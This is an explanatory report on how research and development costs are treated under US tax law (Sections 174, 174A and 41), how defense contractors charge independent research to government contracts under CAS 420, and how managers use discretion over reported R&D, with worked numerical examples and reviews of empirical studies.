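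On July 4, 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act added Section 174A, which lets companies immediately deduct domestic research costs for tax years beginning after 2024. Companies may instead amortize these costs over at least five years, starting when they first benefit from the research, or over ten years under a separate option. They must still amortize foreign research costs over fifteen years.

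### The cost of waiting for a deduction

Under the 2022 rule, amortization started at the midpoint of the year in which the company spent the money, so the first year's deduction was half the normal 20%. A company that spent $100 million on domestic research deducted $10 million in the first year, $20 million in each of the next four and $10 million in the sixth.

The table shows the effect on a company that spends $100 million on domestic research every year and pays tax at the federal rate of 21%.

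| Year under the rule | Deduction ($m) | Extra taxable income ($m) | Extra tax ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 6 and later | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Congress restored the immediate deduction after the third year. If it had not, this company would have paid $52.5 million of extra tax over five years and recovered it only if it reduced its research. For foreign research, the first-year deduction on $100 million is only $3.3 million, and a company with steady spending does not deduct a full $100 million until year sixteen.

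The company eventually deducts every dollar it spends, so it loses only the use of the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 8%, the tax saving on $100 million of domestic research falls in value from $21 million to about $17.4 million. Cowx and colleagues calculate that this raises the after-tax cost of research by 4.5%. The chief executive of Raytheon, a defense contractor, said the rule, which he called "our little loan to the government", had cost his company $1.6 billion in 2022.

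A small company may not have the cash to pay tax early. Suppose a startup earns $2 million and spends all of it on domestic research. It can deduct only $200,000 in the first year, so it has taxable income of $1.8 million and owes $378,000 in tax, unless it has earlier losses or credits to use.

### Deferred tax in the shareholder accounts

Amortizing research costs for tax did not change the R&D expense companies reported to shareholders, because they still followed Topic 730. The hypothetical firm from the earlier examples spends $100 million a year on R&D and reports a pre-tax profit of $50 million. Its first year under each tax rule would look like this.

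| $m | Immediate deduction | Five-year amortization |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax in the accounts | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Taxable income | 50.0 | 140.0 |
| Tax owed for the year | 10.5 | 29.4 |
| Deferred tax benefit | 0 | −18.9 |
| Tax expense in the accounts | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Net profit | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| Deferred tax asset at year end | 0 | 18.9 |

The firm owes $18.9 million more in tax, which raises its cash tax from 21% to 59% of pre-tax profit. It can expect lower tax later as it deducts the remaining $90 million, and it records that expected saving as a deferred tax asset, which keeps tax expense and net profit the same. The extra tax appears in the tax note, and in the cash flow statement once the firm pays it. If the firm doubts it will ever have enough taxable income to use the deductions, it must write down the asset, which reduces net profit.

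The income tax notes in companies' financial statements are one of the few places where outsiders can see the tax figure for research. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb reported a deferred tax asset of $1.573 billion for capitalized research at the end of 2022 and none a year earlier. Dividing by the federal corporate tax rate of 21% suggests that the company had about $7.5 billion of research costs still to deduct. The estimate is rough because the asset may include state taxes, and it does not separate domestic research from foreign.

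### Transition choices and the guidance of 2026

When the deduction returned in 2025, companies still had undeducted domestic research costs from 2022 through 2024. They could deduct the whole balance in 2025, split it evenly between 2025 and 2026, or keep to the original schedule. A company that had spent $100 million a year would have $210 million left to deduct. The table adds this balance to the company's deduction for current research.

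| Year | R&D expense in the accounts ($m) | Deduction, balance taken in 2025 ($m) | Deduction, balance split over two years ($m) | Deduction, original schedule ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2023 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2024 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2025 | 100 | 310 | 205 | 160 |
| 2026 | 100 | 100 | 205 | 160 |
| 2027 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 2028 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 130 |
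| 2029 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| **Total** | **800** | **800** | **800** | **800** |

Small businesses, broadly those with average revenue of no more than $31 million, had a fourth choice, which was to apply the new rule back to 2022 and amend their old returns. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025) gave them until July 6, 2026, to do so.

Deducting the whole balance at once could work against the largest corporations, which may owe a minimum tax of 15% on an adjusted version of their accounting profit. They had already subtracted their 2022–2024 research costs from that profit, so the catch-up deduction lowered only their regular taxable income. Suppose a corporation has $2 billion of profit by both measures and deducts a balance of $1.5 billion. Its regular tax falls to $105 million, but the minimum tax is $300 million, and it pays the higher amount. *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters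 Multinational Tax Strategy* (Tucker, Abdoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRS Notice 2026-7, issued in February 2026, allows a matching adjustment to accounting profit. In this example, the adjustment would reduce the corporation's tax to $105 million.

Other companies had wrongly deducted their research costs in full between 2022 and 2024. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-32* (2026), released in September, lets them correct the error and use the catch-up deduction in the same year. Withum's *IRS Clarifies Coordination of Section 174 Method Changes and Accelerated Recovery Elections* gives the example of a company that should have had $800,000 left to deduct at the start of 2025. The company adds $800,000 to its 2025 income to reverse the early deductions, then deducts the same amount, so the correction has almost no effect on its tax for that year.

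In early 2026, it was still unclear whether companies could choose project by project whether to amortize domestic research costs under Section 174A. The AICPA, the accountants' professional institute, asked the IRS to allow this (AICPA 2026).

### Three definitions of research

Sections 174 and 174A generally cover only costs that a company incurs to resolve uncertainty about developing or improving a product, a condition that Topic 730 does not impose. The regulations describe these as research costs in the "experimental or laboratory sense". The sections also cover overhead and patent lawyers' fees, which Topic 730 restricts or excludes, and the costs of any software development.

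The Section 41 credit starts from the same costs but adds three tests. The taxpayer must be seeking technological information based on engineering, computer science or the physical or natural sciences. The work must be aimed at a new or improved product, process or similar item and be done by experimentation. The credit excludes research done abroad or funded by someone else. It covers only staff wages, supplies, computer rental and, in most cases, 65% of payments to contractors.

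The table applies the three definitions to one hypothetical manufacturer.

| Cost ($m) | R&D under Topic 730 | Research costs under Sections 174 and 174A | Qualified research under Section 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of US staff developing a new product | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Supplies used in their experiments | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| US contractor that tests prototypes | 10 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Laboratory in Germany | 20 | 20 | 0 |
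| Rent and power for the US laboratory | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Building an order-tracking system for its own use | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Lawyers for patent applications | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unfinished project bought from another company | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **88** | **100** | **41.5** |

The company expenses the purchased project in its accounts because the project has no alternative future use, but it recovers the price for tax purposes under different rules. The order-tracking system is internal-use software, so the company does not include its cost in R&D expense. The system also does not qualify for the research credit, because it fails the additional innovation tests that apply to software for a company's own use.

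Under Section 174A, the company immediately deducts the $80 million of domestic costs, but only about $0.7 million of the German laboratory's $20 million if that spending is new. The year's deduction is then about $80.7 million, which matches none of the three totals. Under the 2022 rule, the company would have deducted a total of $8.7 million.

The credit is also much smaller than the qualified total. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes two versions, a regular credit of 20% and a simpler one of 14%, each applied only to spending above a base. In the 14% version, the base is half the average of the previous three years' qualified research spending. If this company's qualified spending has been steady at $41.5 million, the credit is 14% of $20.75 million, or $2.9 million. The company must then either subtract the credit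 from its research deduction or accept a credit 21% smaller, about $2.3 million. By comparison, the deduction of domestic costs is worth $16.8 million.

The 2025 law also tied the Section 41 research credit more closely to the rules for deducting research costs. The credit used to be limited to costs that a company "may" treat as research under Section 174, and it is now limited to costs that "are treated" as domestic research under Section 174A. Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025) warns that a company that finds more qualifying costs after filing may struggle to claim them. According to Tucker and colleagues, a congressional committee's explanation of May 2026 indicates that the new wording was not meant to narrow the credit.

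For tax years beginning in 2026, most companies claiming the research credit must also report it by project, describing the projects that make up 80% of their qualified costs, up to fifty projects. The IRS will therefore receive project-level figures that Topic 730 does not require companies to give shareholders. Hehle (2026), in *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study*, argues that the spreadsheets and interviews most accounting firms rely on are poorly suited to reporting by project.

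### How companies responded to amortization

Because the 2022 change applied to tax years beginning in 2022, researchers could compare companies with different year-ends. A company whose year ended in December 2022 had to amortize that year's research costs, while one whose year ended in September, October or November 2022 could still deduct them immediately. Cowx and colleagues compared the two groups from 2019 through 2022. They studied 1,011 listed US companies, 918 of them with December year-ends, and weighted the groups to make them similar in size, age, profitability and other traits.

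Cash taxes at the affected companies rose from an average of about 20% of pre-tax profit, an increase of 9.6 to 10.9 percentage points relative to the other companies. Their R&D fell by 0.6% of total assets, or 4.5% of average R&D. The decline was concentrated in particular groups.

| Affected companies | Fall in R&D as a share of assets | Fall relative to the group's average R&D |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 4.5% |
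| Most research-intensive third | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Operating only in the United States | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Negative operating cash flow | about 3% | 14.0% |

Companies with easier access to money largely maintained their research. They bought back fewer shares and, by some measures, spent less on buildings and equipment.

An average fall of 4.5% is plausible for a rule that raised the after-tax cost of research by about the same percentage. The larger cuts at companies short of cash suggest that the immediate tax bill mattered more to them than the lost value of delayed deductions. But young companies also struggled to raise money in 2022, particularly in biotechnology, and many of them owed no tax under either rule. Cowx and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the test on companies that probably had taxable income, and still found cuts among those short of cash. They also found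 no sign that the comparison group had rushed research into 2022 to beat the deadline, which would have exaggerated the effect.

The average result is less certain than the table suggests. When Cowx and colleagues kept only the affected companies that had disclosed capitalized research in their tax notes, the estimate was the same size but no longer statistically significant. They also measured research by the R&D expense reported to shareholders, so some of the fall could come from companies recording the same spending under another category. One of them, Rebecca Lester, has said that companies might consider reclassifying expenses out of research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2024).

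The dollar totals are less reliable than the percentages. Cowx and colleagues estimate a first-year fall of $41.6 billion across all the affected companies by multiplying 0.6% by the companies' average assets of $7.5 billion and then by 918. But small, research-heavy companies raise the average ratio of R&D to assets, while large companies hold most of the assets. Taking 4.5% of the sample's average R&D of $304 million instead gives about $14 million per company, or $13 billion in total.

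Cowx and colleagues emphasize an estimate of $18.0 billion for the most research-intensive third of companies. The July 2024 draft of *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* put it at $12.2 billion. ITIF (2024), a technology policy institute, described that draft's result for these companies as a 3.8% cut in research. The 3.8% appears to be a share of total assets, which would make the percentage cut in research about three times as large.

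Software companies blamed the rule for weak hiring because it made them amortize programmers' pay. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, says the rule may have contributed to the fall in US hiring from 2023 to 2025, but that the end of near-zero interest rates mattered more.

An immediate deduction is worth most to a company that has profits to deduct it from. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) found that from 2012 to 2016, when companies could still deduct research immediately, the average company's deductions and credits were worth 41 cents per dollar of R&D before accounting for delays in using them, and 36 cents after. Young, small companies with losses realized only 23 cents. Section 174A therefore does less for a startup with no revenue than for an established company doing the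 same research.

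## How defense contractors charge their own research to the government

Tax deductions and credits return part of a company's research costs. A defense contractor can recover more by including research in the overhead it charges to government contracts. The US Defense Department reimburses about $4 billion to $5 billion a year this way, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020).

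### Research the government did not order

Independent research and development (IR&D) is work that contractors choose themselves. It includes basic research, applied research, development and studies of possible new systems, but not work that a contract requires or a grant pays for. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, covers IR&D in *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*. Bid and proposal costs, the costs of preparing offers for possible contracts, are a separate category, but companies charge them to contracts in the same way.

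IR&D overlaps heavily with R&D expense in the shareholder accounts, but the totals can differ. For example, the FAR definition excludes work on production methods the company does not intend to sell, while Topic 730 includes new processes for a company's own use.

Lichtenberg (1988) points out in *Government Subsidies to Private Military R&D Investment* that defense contractors report independent research and development (IR&D) to shareholders as research they fund themselves. Their reported R&D expense therefore includes spending that the government reimburses, even though it excludes research that customers order.

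Any customer helps pay for its suppliers' research. When an airline buys an engine, part of the price helps pay for designing the next one. But when the government bases a price on a contractor's costs, the contractor recovers its research spending only if the rules count research as a cost. An older GAO report supported treating independent research and development (IR&D) as a necessary cost of doing business and a way to promote competition and advance technology. GAO had also considered paying for the research through direct contracts, or allowing recovery only if the research benefited the contract being charged. Direct contracts would give the Defense Department more control, but it would have to know what research to ask for.

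Lichtenberg, an economist, gives another reason for the government to share the cost of contractors' research. The government already rewards successful research with profitable weapons contracts, but a contractor may spend years on research and then lose the competition. Paying part of the cost along the way reduces the contractor's risk, which may be cheaper than making the contracts profitable enough to compensate for it.

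### From project to contract

Cost Accounting Standard 420 (CAS 420) governs how contractors measure IR&D and divide it among contracts. The federal Cost Accounting Standards Board issued it in 1979, after finding that contractors allocated these costs by sales, labor hours, headcount and several other measures. According to the Board's explanation, reprinted in GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420*, its staff visited more than 50 contractors and found that all of them already tracked IR&D by project.

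The standard, which FindLaw reproduces, has four main steps:

1. The contractor collects costs by project. It charges each project with the costs it would charge directly to a contract for the same work, such as engineers' pay and materials. It may group small projects together.
2. It adds a share of overhead, such as laboratory rent. It does not add general and administrative expense, the cost of running the business unit as a whole.
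3. It passes the cost of any project that benefits several units through the head office. The head office charges each project to the units it can identify with that project, and spreads the remaining research over all units on the base it uses for its other general costs.
4. Each unit combines its own projects with its share of head-office research. It spreads this total, called a pool, over all its contracts on the base it uses for general and administrative expense.

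In one of the standard's official illustrations, also on FindLaw, one of a company's ten units does research that benefits itself and two others. Only those three units share the cost.

Suppose a company has two units, an aircraft electronics unit with a cost base of $600 million and another unit with a cost base of $300 million. The head office spends $7.5 million on materials research for both and splits the expense between them in proportion to their cost bases.

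| The unit's IR&D | $m |
|---|---|
| Sensor project: staff, materials and tests | 12 |
| Sensor project: overhead | 6 |
| Navigation project: staff, materials and tests | 5 |
| Navigation project: overhead | 2 |
| Two-thirds of the head office's materials research | 5 |
| **Pool** | **30** |

The unit divides its $30 million pool by its $600 million cost base to get a rate of 5%, which it applies to every contract.

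| Contract | Cost before IR&D ($m) | IR&D at 5% ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force fighter upgrade, costs reimbursed | 120 | 6 |
| Navy radar, fixed price | 300 | 15 |
| Airline equipment, fixed price | 180 | 9 |
| **Total** | **600** | **30** |

The contractor charges $6 million to the fighter contract even if none of the research concerns fighters. The Board had considered matching research to product lines, but the Defense Department warned that an earlier attempt had led to "endless arguments with contractors" over what a product line was.

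If a contract's share of the research cost is much larger or smaller than its benefit from the research, the contractor and the government may agree on a special allocation. If they agree that the airline contract should bear only $2 million, the unit spreads the other $28 million over the remaining $420 million of costs, and the fighter contract's share rises from $6 million to $8 million. A contractor could use such an adjustment to make its commercial products cheaper at the government's expense, which is one reason to require the government's consent.

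### Which costs the government accepts

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a contractor can recover independent research and development (IR&D) costs that are allocable and reasonable. A cost is allocable to a contract if the contractor can assign it based on how much the contract benefits or on some other fair relationship. It is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would have paid as much.

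Contractors generally cannot charge the government for research costs from earlier years. There is an exception for a company that developed a specific product at its own risk, expecting to recover the cost through sales. If the company had no government business at the time and meets the other conditions, it can charge the government for part of that research, even though it expensed the research in its shareholder accounts years earlier. In 1979, the Cost Accounting Standards Board noted that the FASB's Statement No. 2 concerns financial reporting and does not determine which costs should be charged to a contract.

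Contractors and the government have also disputed which work a contract "requires." Suppose the electronics unit does $10 million of design work that helps it fulfill the airline contract. The unit charges the whole cost to the airline contract if that contract requires the work, but assigns 70% of it, or $7 million, to the two military contracts if the work is IR&D. In *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that ATK had properly treated development costs as indirect, partly because its contract with Mitsubishi did not specifically require the work. Under the stricter audit guidance that GAO describes, auditors should watch for work that is necessary to perform a contract even if the contract does not mention it.

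The Defense Department adds its own conditions for major contractors, which GAO defines as those that charged more than $11 million of IR&D to covered contracts in the previous year. The Department's rule, *231.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*, does not count fixed-price contracts without cost incentives as covered. At the time of GAO's study, major contractors could recover costs only for research of "potential interest" to the Department. They also had to enter each project in a database at least once a year and again when it ended.

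The Department has tried to follow contractors' research more closely without choosing the projects. From 2016, major contractors had to discuss each project with a Department official before starting it. They complained about the burden, and the Department dropped the requirement in 2018. A law Congress passed in 2016 protects a contractor's choice of technologies if its chief executive determines that the spending will advance the Department's needs.

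### Audits and disallowed costs

A contractor and the government usually settle the rate for independent research and development (IR&D) twice. Before the work, they negotiate forecast rates for pricing new contracts. Within six months after its financial year ends, the contractor submits its actual costs, and the two sides negotiate final rates. Disputes can delay the final rates, but the two sides must settle within seven years.

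The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines the costs and advises the contracting officers, most of whom work for the Defense Contract Management Agency. Auditors choose what to test based on risk, so a large or fast-growing research budget gets more attention. They first check that the project is in the database, because the contractor cannot recover the cost of an unregistered project. They then check that the work fits the definition of IR&D, that the cost is allowable and that the contractor divided it correctly among contracts. Engineers may interview the people leading the research.

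If auditors question a cost, the contractor can respond with more evidence before the contracting officer decides, but the officer can suspend payment in the meantime. Suppose the electronics unit forgot to register a $3 million project. The recoverable pool falls to $27 million and the rate to 4.5%, so the unit recovers $5.4 million instead of $6 million on the fighter contract, a loss of $600,000. The prices of its two fixed-price contracts do not change.

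In forecast rates settled between October 2014 and February 2020, the Defense Department questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in projected independent research and development costs. It removed $202 million, or 1.4% of the projected amount. Officials told GAO that additional paperwork often resolved their questions. The low percentage could mean that most claims were sound or that reviewers missed problems, since they did not examine every project in full. It also does not reflect audits of costs that contractors had already incurred.

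### What contractors gain from spending more

In the 1980s, the Department negotiated a yearly ceiling on IR&D with each major contractor. Nearly all spent more than their ceiling, so an extra dollar of research seemed to bring no extra reimbursement. Lichtenberg suspected that higher spending raised later ceilings. He used data on about 275 contractors from 1985 and 1986 to estimate how each ceiling depended on the previous year's spending and ceiling.

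A contractor that spent 1% more on IR&D had a ceiling about 0.2% higher the next year. If it kept up the higher spending, the ceiling eventually rose by 0.75%. Lichtenberg combined this with the Department's 69.5% share of the contractors' sales and the ratio of total ceilings to total spending:

Long-run subsidy per extra dollar = 0.695 × 0.750 × ($3,515 million ÷ $4,971 million) ≈ $0.37

He found a subsidy of about 41 cents per dollar when he analyzed IR&D together with bid and proposal costs. The research tax credit at the time was worth 7 or 8 cents per dollar.

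These estimates use two years of data. A contractor expecting more military sales might have both spent more on research and negotiated a higher ceiling, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of spending on the ceiling. Lichtenberg also did not measure how much additional research the subsidy produced.

The current FAR rule has no negotiated ceiling, but his point that reimbursement can come later still applies. If the electronics unit spends an extra $1 million on IR&D, it assigns $700,000 to its military contracts. The unit recovers only the $200,000 assigned to the fighter contract now, because the Navy's price is fixed. It may recover more through higher prices on future contracts, although a higher rate makes its bids less competitive.

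GAO found that the Defense Department's reimbursements grew by about 12% a year from 2014 to 2018. Yet a Defense Department study, quoted in *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances* by the government watchdog group POGO, found that IR&D and capital investment took a smaller share of contractors' spending in the 2010s than in the 2000s, while payments to shareholders increased. Reimbursements can grow in dollars even as research shrinks as a share of what contractors spend.

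### What the Department did with the project data

The Defense Technical Information Center runs the project database, which it said was meant to help find contractors with useful expertise and avoid duplicate research. GAO found in 2020 that neither the Defense Department nor the military services reviewed IR&D projects when planning their own research. The Air Force made more than 55% of the database searches in 2019, mainly to choose projects to discuss at meetings with contractors.

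GAO itself classified the 2,242 projects that contractors completed in fiscal year 2018 and found that 38% matched one of the Defense Department's ten technology priorities, which included hypersonics and artificial intelligence. In a sample of projects completed from 2014 to 2018, it classified 67% as aimed at incremental improvements and 14% as aimed at riskier, potentially "disruptive" technology. The remaining 19% had too little detail to classify.

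These percentages count projects, not money, but GAO's conclusions describe the 38% as a share of IR&D funding. It also compares the 14% with the 20% of research funds that innovative commercial companies devote to disruptive work, which mixes the two measures. GAO could not use dollar figures from the database because contractors had entered an estimated cost of $1 for many projects. Contractors had to enter a project in the database to be paid for it, but they did not have to report its final cost there.

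The Lexington Institute, a think tank, objected that contractors began the projects before the priorities existed and that GAO had left out secret research. It also argued that closer alignment could make independent research less valuable. The objection about timing makes the 38% a weaker measure of how contractors responded to the priorities, but it does not affect GAO's finding that planners made little use of the database.

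The Department accepted both of GAO's recommendations. In 2021 it endorsed new database fields for a project's priority area, category, type of innovation and cost. It also promised to require an annual review of IR&D projects. GAO still lists that recommendation as open, but last updated its status in July 2023.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Congress has reduced the number of contracts subject to the Cost Accounting Standards. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 raises the threshold for a single contract from $2.5 million to $35 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A contractor must comply with the full set of standards once its covered awards reach $100 million in a year, up from $50 million. Contractors below that level follow only some of the standards, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise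 the Dollar Thresholds* (2025). GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) reports that the Cost Accounting Standards Board issued a rule in September 2026 that raised the thresholds effective October 1.

A contractor below the CAS thresholds must still follow most of the IR&D rules, because the FAR applies much of CAS 420 to contracts that the standards don't cover. For these contracts, the FAR replaces the allocation steps with a similar method based on general and administrative expense, and the contracting officer may approve a different base if the result is unfair. The 2025 rewrite of the FAR kept the IR&D section, as Schwabe's *Part 31* (2025) shows.

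The Board has also been removing standards that overlap with US GAAP. *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Board rescinded two standards and most of two others, effective August 7. CAS 420 was not among the four.

In September, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Defense Department to remove accounting and audit barriers that discourage companies from military work (U.S. Department of War, *Deputy Secretary of War Directs Actions to Foster One Strong Industrial Base*). The Department plans to move from the government's cost standards to US GAAP (Cohn, 2026, *Pentagon to start using U.S. GAAP instead of cost accounting*). Former Pentagon official David Berteau predicts "a long journey" before the change reaches contracts (Federal News Network, 2026, *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with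 GAAP*). In August, Feinberg had already ordered software to automate access to contractors' financial systems (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*). This could let auditors check project costs without relying on what contractors enter in the database.

US GAAP could replace some of the rules for measuring IR&D, but Topic 730 has no method for dividing a company's own research among its customers. As long as the government reimburses IR&D through overhead, it will need a rule for deciding how much of the electronics unit's $30 million to charge to the fighter contract.

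## How managers use discretion over reported R&D

Unlike contract auditors, readers of shareholder accounts usually see only a single R&D total. Managers can influence that total in several ways. The table applies four of them to the hypothetical firm from the earlier examples, which has $290 million of revenue.

| What managers do | Usual motive | Reported R&D ($m) | Other costs ($m) | Profit before tax ($m) | Evidence researchers look for |
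|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 100 | 140 | 50 | |
| Cut $10 million of research | Reach a profit target | 90 | 140 | 60 | Slower R&D growth at companies that just reach a target, then fewer patents |
| Move $10 million of office costs into R&D | Impress investors | 110 | 130 | 50 | High R&D alongside unusually low other costs |
| Report no R&D figure | Secrecy, or costs that are hard to separate | Blank | 240 | 50 | Patents at a company that reports no R&D |
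| Relabel $10 million of ordinary costs as research | Obtain a tax benefit | 110 | 130 | 50 | Companies crowded just above a tax threshold |

Readers cannot distinguish these behaviors from ordinary business decisions using the R&D figure alone. A rise from $100 million to $110 million may come from doing more research or only from relabeling other expenses as R&D. Researchers therefore compare R&D with figures such as profit targets, other expenses and patents.

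### Cutting research to reach a profit target

Because US companies expense their research, cutting it raises profit at once. Any harm to their products comes later, perhaps under a different chief executive.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80% of those surveyed said they would reduce discretionary spending, such as R&D, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 78% said they would give up economic value for smoother earnings. The spending question combined R&D with advertising and maintenance, so the 80% does not show how many would cut R&D.

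The researchers were surprised that the executives preferred cutting spending to making accounting adjustments, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The survey took place in late 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, so executives may have been more willing to admit to cutting a budget than to manipulating the accounts.

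Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for discretionary R&D cuts at about 1,500 US companies, most of them large, between 1990 and 2018. He compared each year's profit with analysts' median forecast from the start of the year. Profits landed just above the forecast much more often than just below it, by a ratio of about 1.8 to 1 from 2003 to 2018.

Terry then fitted separate lines relating R&D growth to the forecast error for companies below and above the forecast, and measured the gap between the lines at the point where profit equals the forecast. R&D grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just reached the forecast than at those that just missed. At the hypothetical firm, a $4.4 million cut would raise profit from $45.6 million to $50 million. Selling and administrative expense also grew more slowly, by 3.5 points. Spending on buildings and equipment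 showed no clear gap, which makes sense because cutting it barely changes the current year's profit.

A fall in R&D expense could also come from accounting. In *Accounting for R&D*, Canace, Jackson and colleagues surveyed 184 financial officers, more than 90% of whom said their company capitalized some R&D spending. On average, companies capitalized about 22% of their R&D spending. A company could therefore lower its R&D expense by buying more research inputs that it can capitalize, such as general-purpose equipment. Companies that did this to reach a target should show faster growth in capital spending, but Terry found no faster growth.

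Patents provide a check that does not depend on the accounts. Over the next four years, growth in new patents was 23 percentage points lower at companies that had just reached the forecast. Growth in patents weighted by later citations, a rough measure of importance, was also lower. This suggests these companies reduced actual research.

Terry cautions that the gap does not measure the effect of meeting a target, because some companies meet it by cutting research and so do not land on one side or the other at random. The gap is evidence that some managers respond to the target, just as a cluster of tax returns just below an income limit suggests that people respond to the limit. Managers have personal reasons to meet the target. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just reached the forecast earned 3.6% more and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following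 year. The average departure rate was 12.3%.

Investors may also learn something about a company when it reaches a target by cutting research. Terry's model implies that companies with better underlying business can make such a cut more easily, so they are overrepresented among those that just reach their targets. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) proposes signaling as an explanation for investment decisions that look short-sighted.

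Pressure can also improve how a company uses its research budget. In *Innovation Under Pressure*, Kronlund, Tseng and colleagues studied companies with an incentive to buy back shares to reach an earnings-per-share target. These companies' later patents were cited more and were worth more. The gains were concentrated among companies that already innovated efficiently and that reorganized their research without cutting it. The companies Terry studied faced a different choice, because cutting research raises profit directly, while a buyback raises earnings per share by reducing the number of shares.

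#### Executives near retirement

A chief executive about to retire may have little reason to pay for research that will benefit a successor. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives of US companies in research-intensive industries spent less on R&D in their final years in office. The effect was weaker among those who owned more of the company's shares. Dechow and Sloan found no similar fall in investments that companies capitalize, which suggests that the executives were protecting reported profit.

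Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman replied in 1993 that poor performance could explain the pattern, since a struggling company may both cut research and replace its chief executive. Robert Gibbons and Murphy found the opposite pattern in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, reporting that spending on R&D and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's final years. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* adds that a board can see the R&D figure, so a cut does not easily deceive it. The paper cites evidence from Shijun Cheng (2004) that boards adjust the pay of executives near retirement to discourage such cuts. The evidence that executives cut R&D before retirement is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they cut it to meet profit targets.

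#### The influence of shareholders

In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior*, Bushee (1998) asked whether professional investors encourage companies to cut R&D. He focused on companies whose earnings had fallen by little enough that an R&D cut could reverse the decline. For example, if a firm's profit before R&D falls from $150 million to $145 million, it can keep its reported profit at $50 million by cutting R&D from $100 million to $95 million.

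Companies with more institutional ownership were less likely to cut R&D. But companies held largely by institutions that traded frequently and bought shares with rising prices were more likely to cut it. In *Do Institution Investors Exacerbate Managerial Myopia?*, McConnell and Wahal (1998) found no evidence that institutions cause short-sighted behavior, and concluded that their presence allows companies to invest more in R&D. Selection could explain some of this, since long-term investors may prefer companies that already protect their research budgets.

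#### The cost to the economy

Boards may tolerate profit targets that can lead managers to cut research because those targets can benefit shareholders. In Terry's model, managers like research more than shareholders do, because it brings them prestige and a larger company to run. Profit targets restrain them, and Terry estimates that this raises the value of the average company by about 1.25%.

The economy as a whole loses, because other companies build on research they did not pay for. Terry estimates that without the pressure, US economic growth would be about 0.05 percentage points a year faster, which would raise output by about 0.25% over five years. He puts the loss to households at roughly 1% of their consumption.

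The loss comes from both less research on average and badly timed cuts, so Terry could not calculate it by adding up the gaps at the profit target. The estimate also depends on the assumption that managers would otherwise spend too much on research from their shareholders' point of view. If they would not overspend, the pressure could also reduce the value of their companies.

### Moving costs between lines

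Classification shifting leaves total profit unchanged, so it matters only if readers care about particular lines of the income statement. It does not sacrifice research, as cutting R&D spending does, or reduce next year's profit, as recording revenue early does. Auditors may also scrutinize a cost recorded on the wrong line less than one left out of the accounts.

#### McVay's test

McVay (2006), in *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting*, developed a widely used test for classification shifting, the movement of ordinary costs into special items. Special items are unusual or infrequent charges, such as restructuring costs. Analysts usually leave them out of their forecasts, so a company can meet a forecast by including ordinary salaries or legal fees in a restructuring charge. The food company Borden included $192 million of marketing costs in such a charge, according to the SEC.

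McVay defined core earnings as sales minus the cost of goods sold and selling, general and administrative expense, divided by sales. She left out special items and depreciation. The test has three steps:

1. Predict each company's core earnings from other companies in the same industry and year. The model uses the previous year's core earnings, sales relative to operating assets, sales growth, and this year's and last year's accruals (the difference between profit and operating cash flow).
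2. Subtract the prediction from reported core earnings to get unexpected core earnings.
3. Check whether unexpected core earnings rise with special items, and whether the improvement disappears in the following year.

Suppose the model predicts core earnings of 10% of sales, but a company with a large restructuring charge reports 11%. The extra point could come from ordinary costs that the company included in the charge, or from efficiency gains due to the restructuring. Efficiency gains should last, but ordinary costs return to core expenses the next year unless the company takes another charge.

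Across 76,901 company-years from 1989 to 2003, each extra dollar of special items came with 2.2 cents of unexpected core earnings. McVay therefore estimated that about 2.2% of special items were misclassified ordinary costs. Among companies that just reached analysts' forecasts, the estimated share was as high as 16.2%. The increase in core earnings tended to reverse the next year, except at companies that reported another special item.

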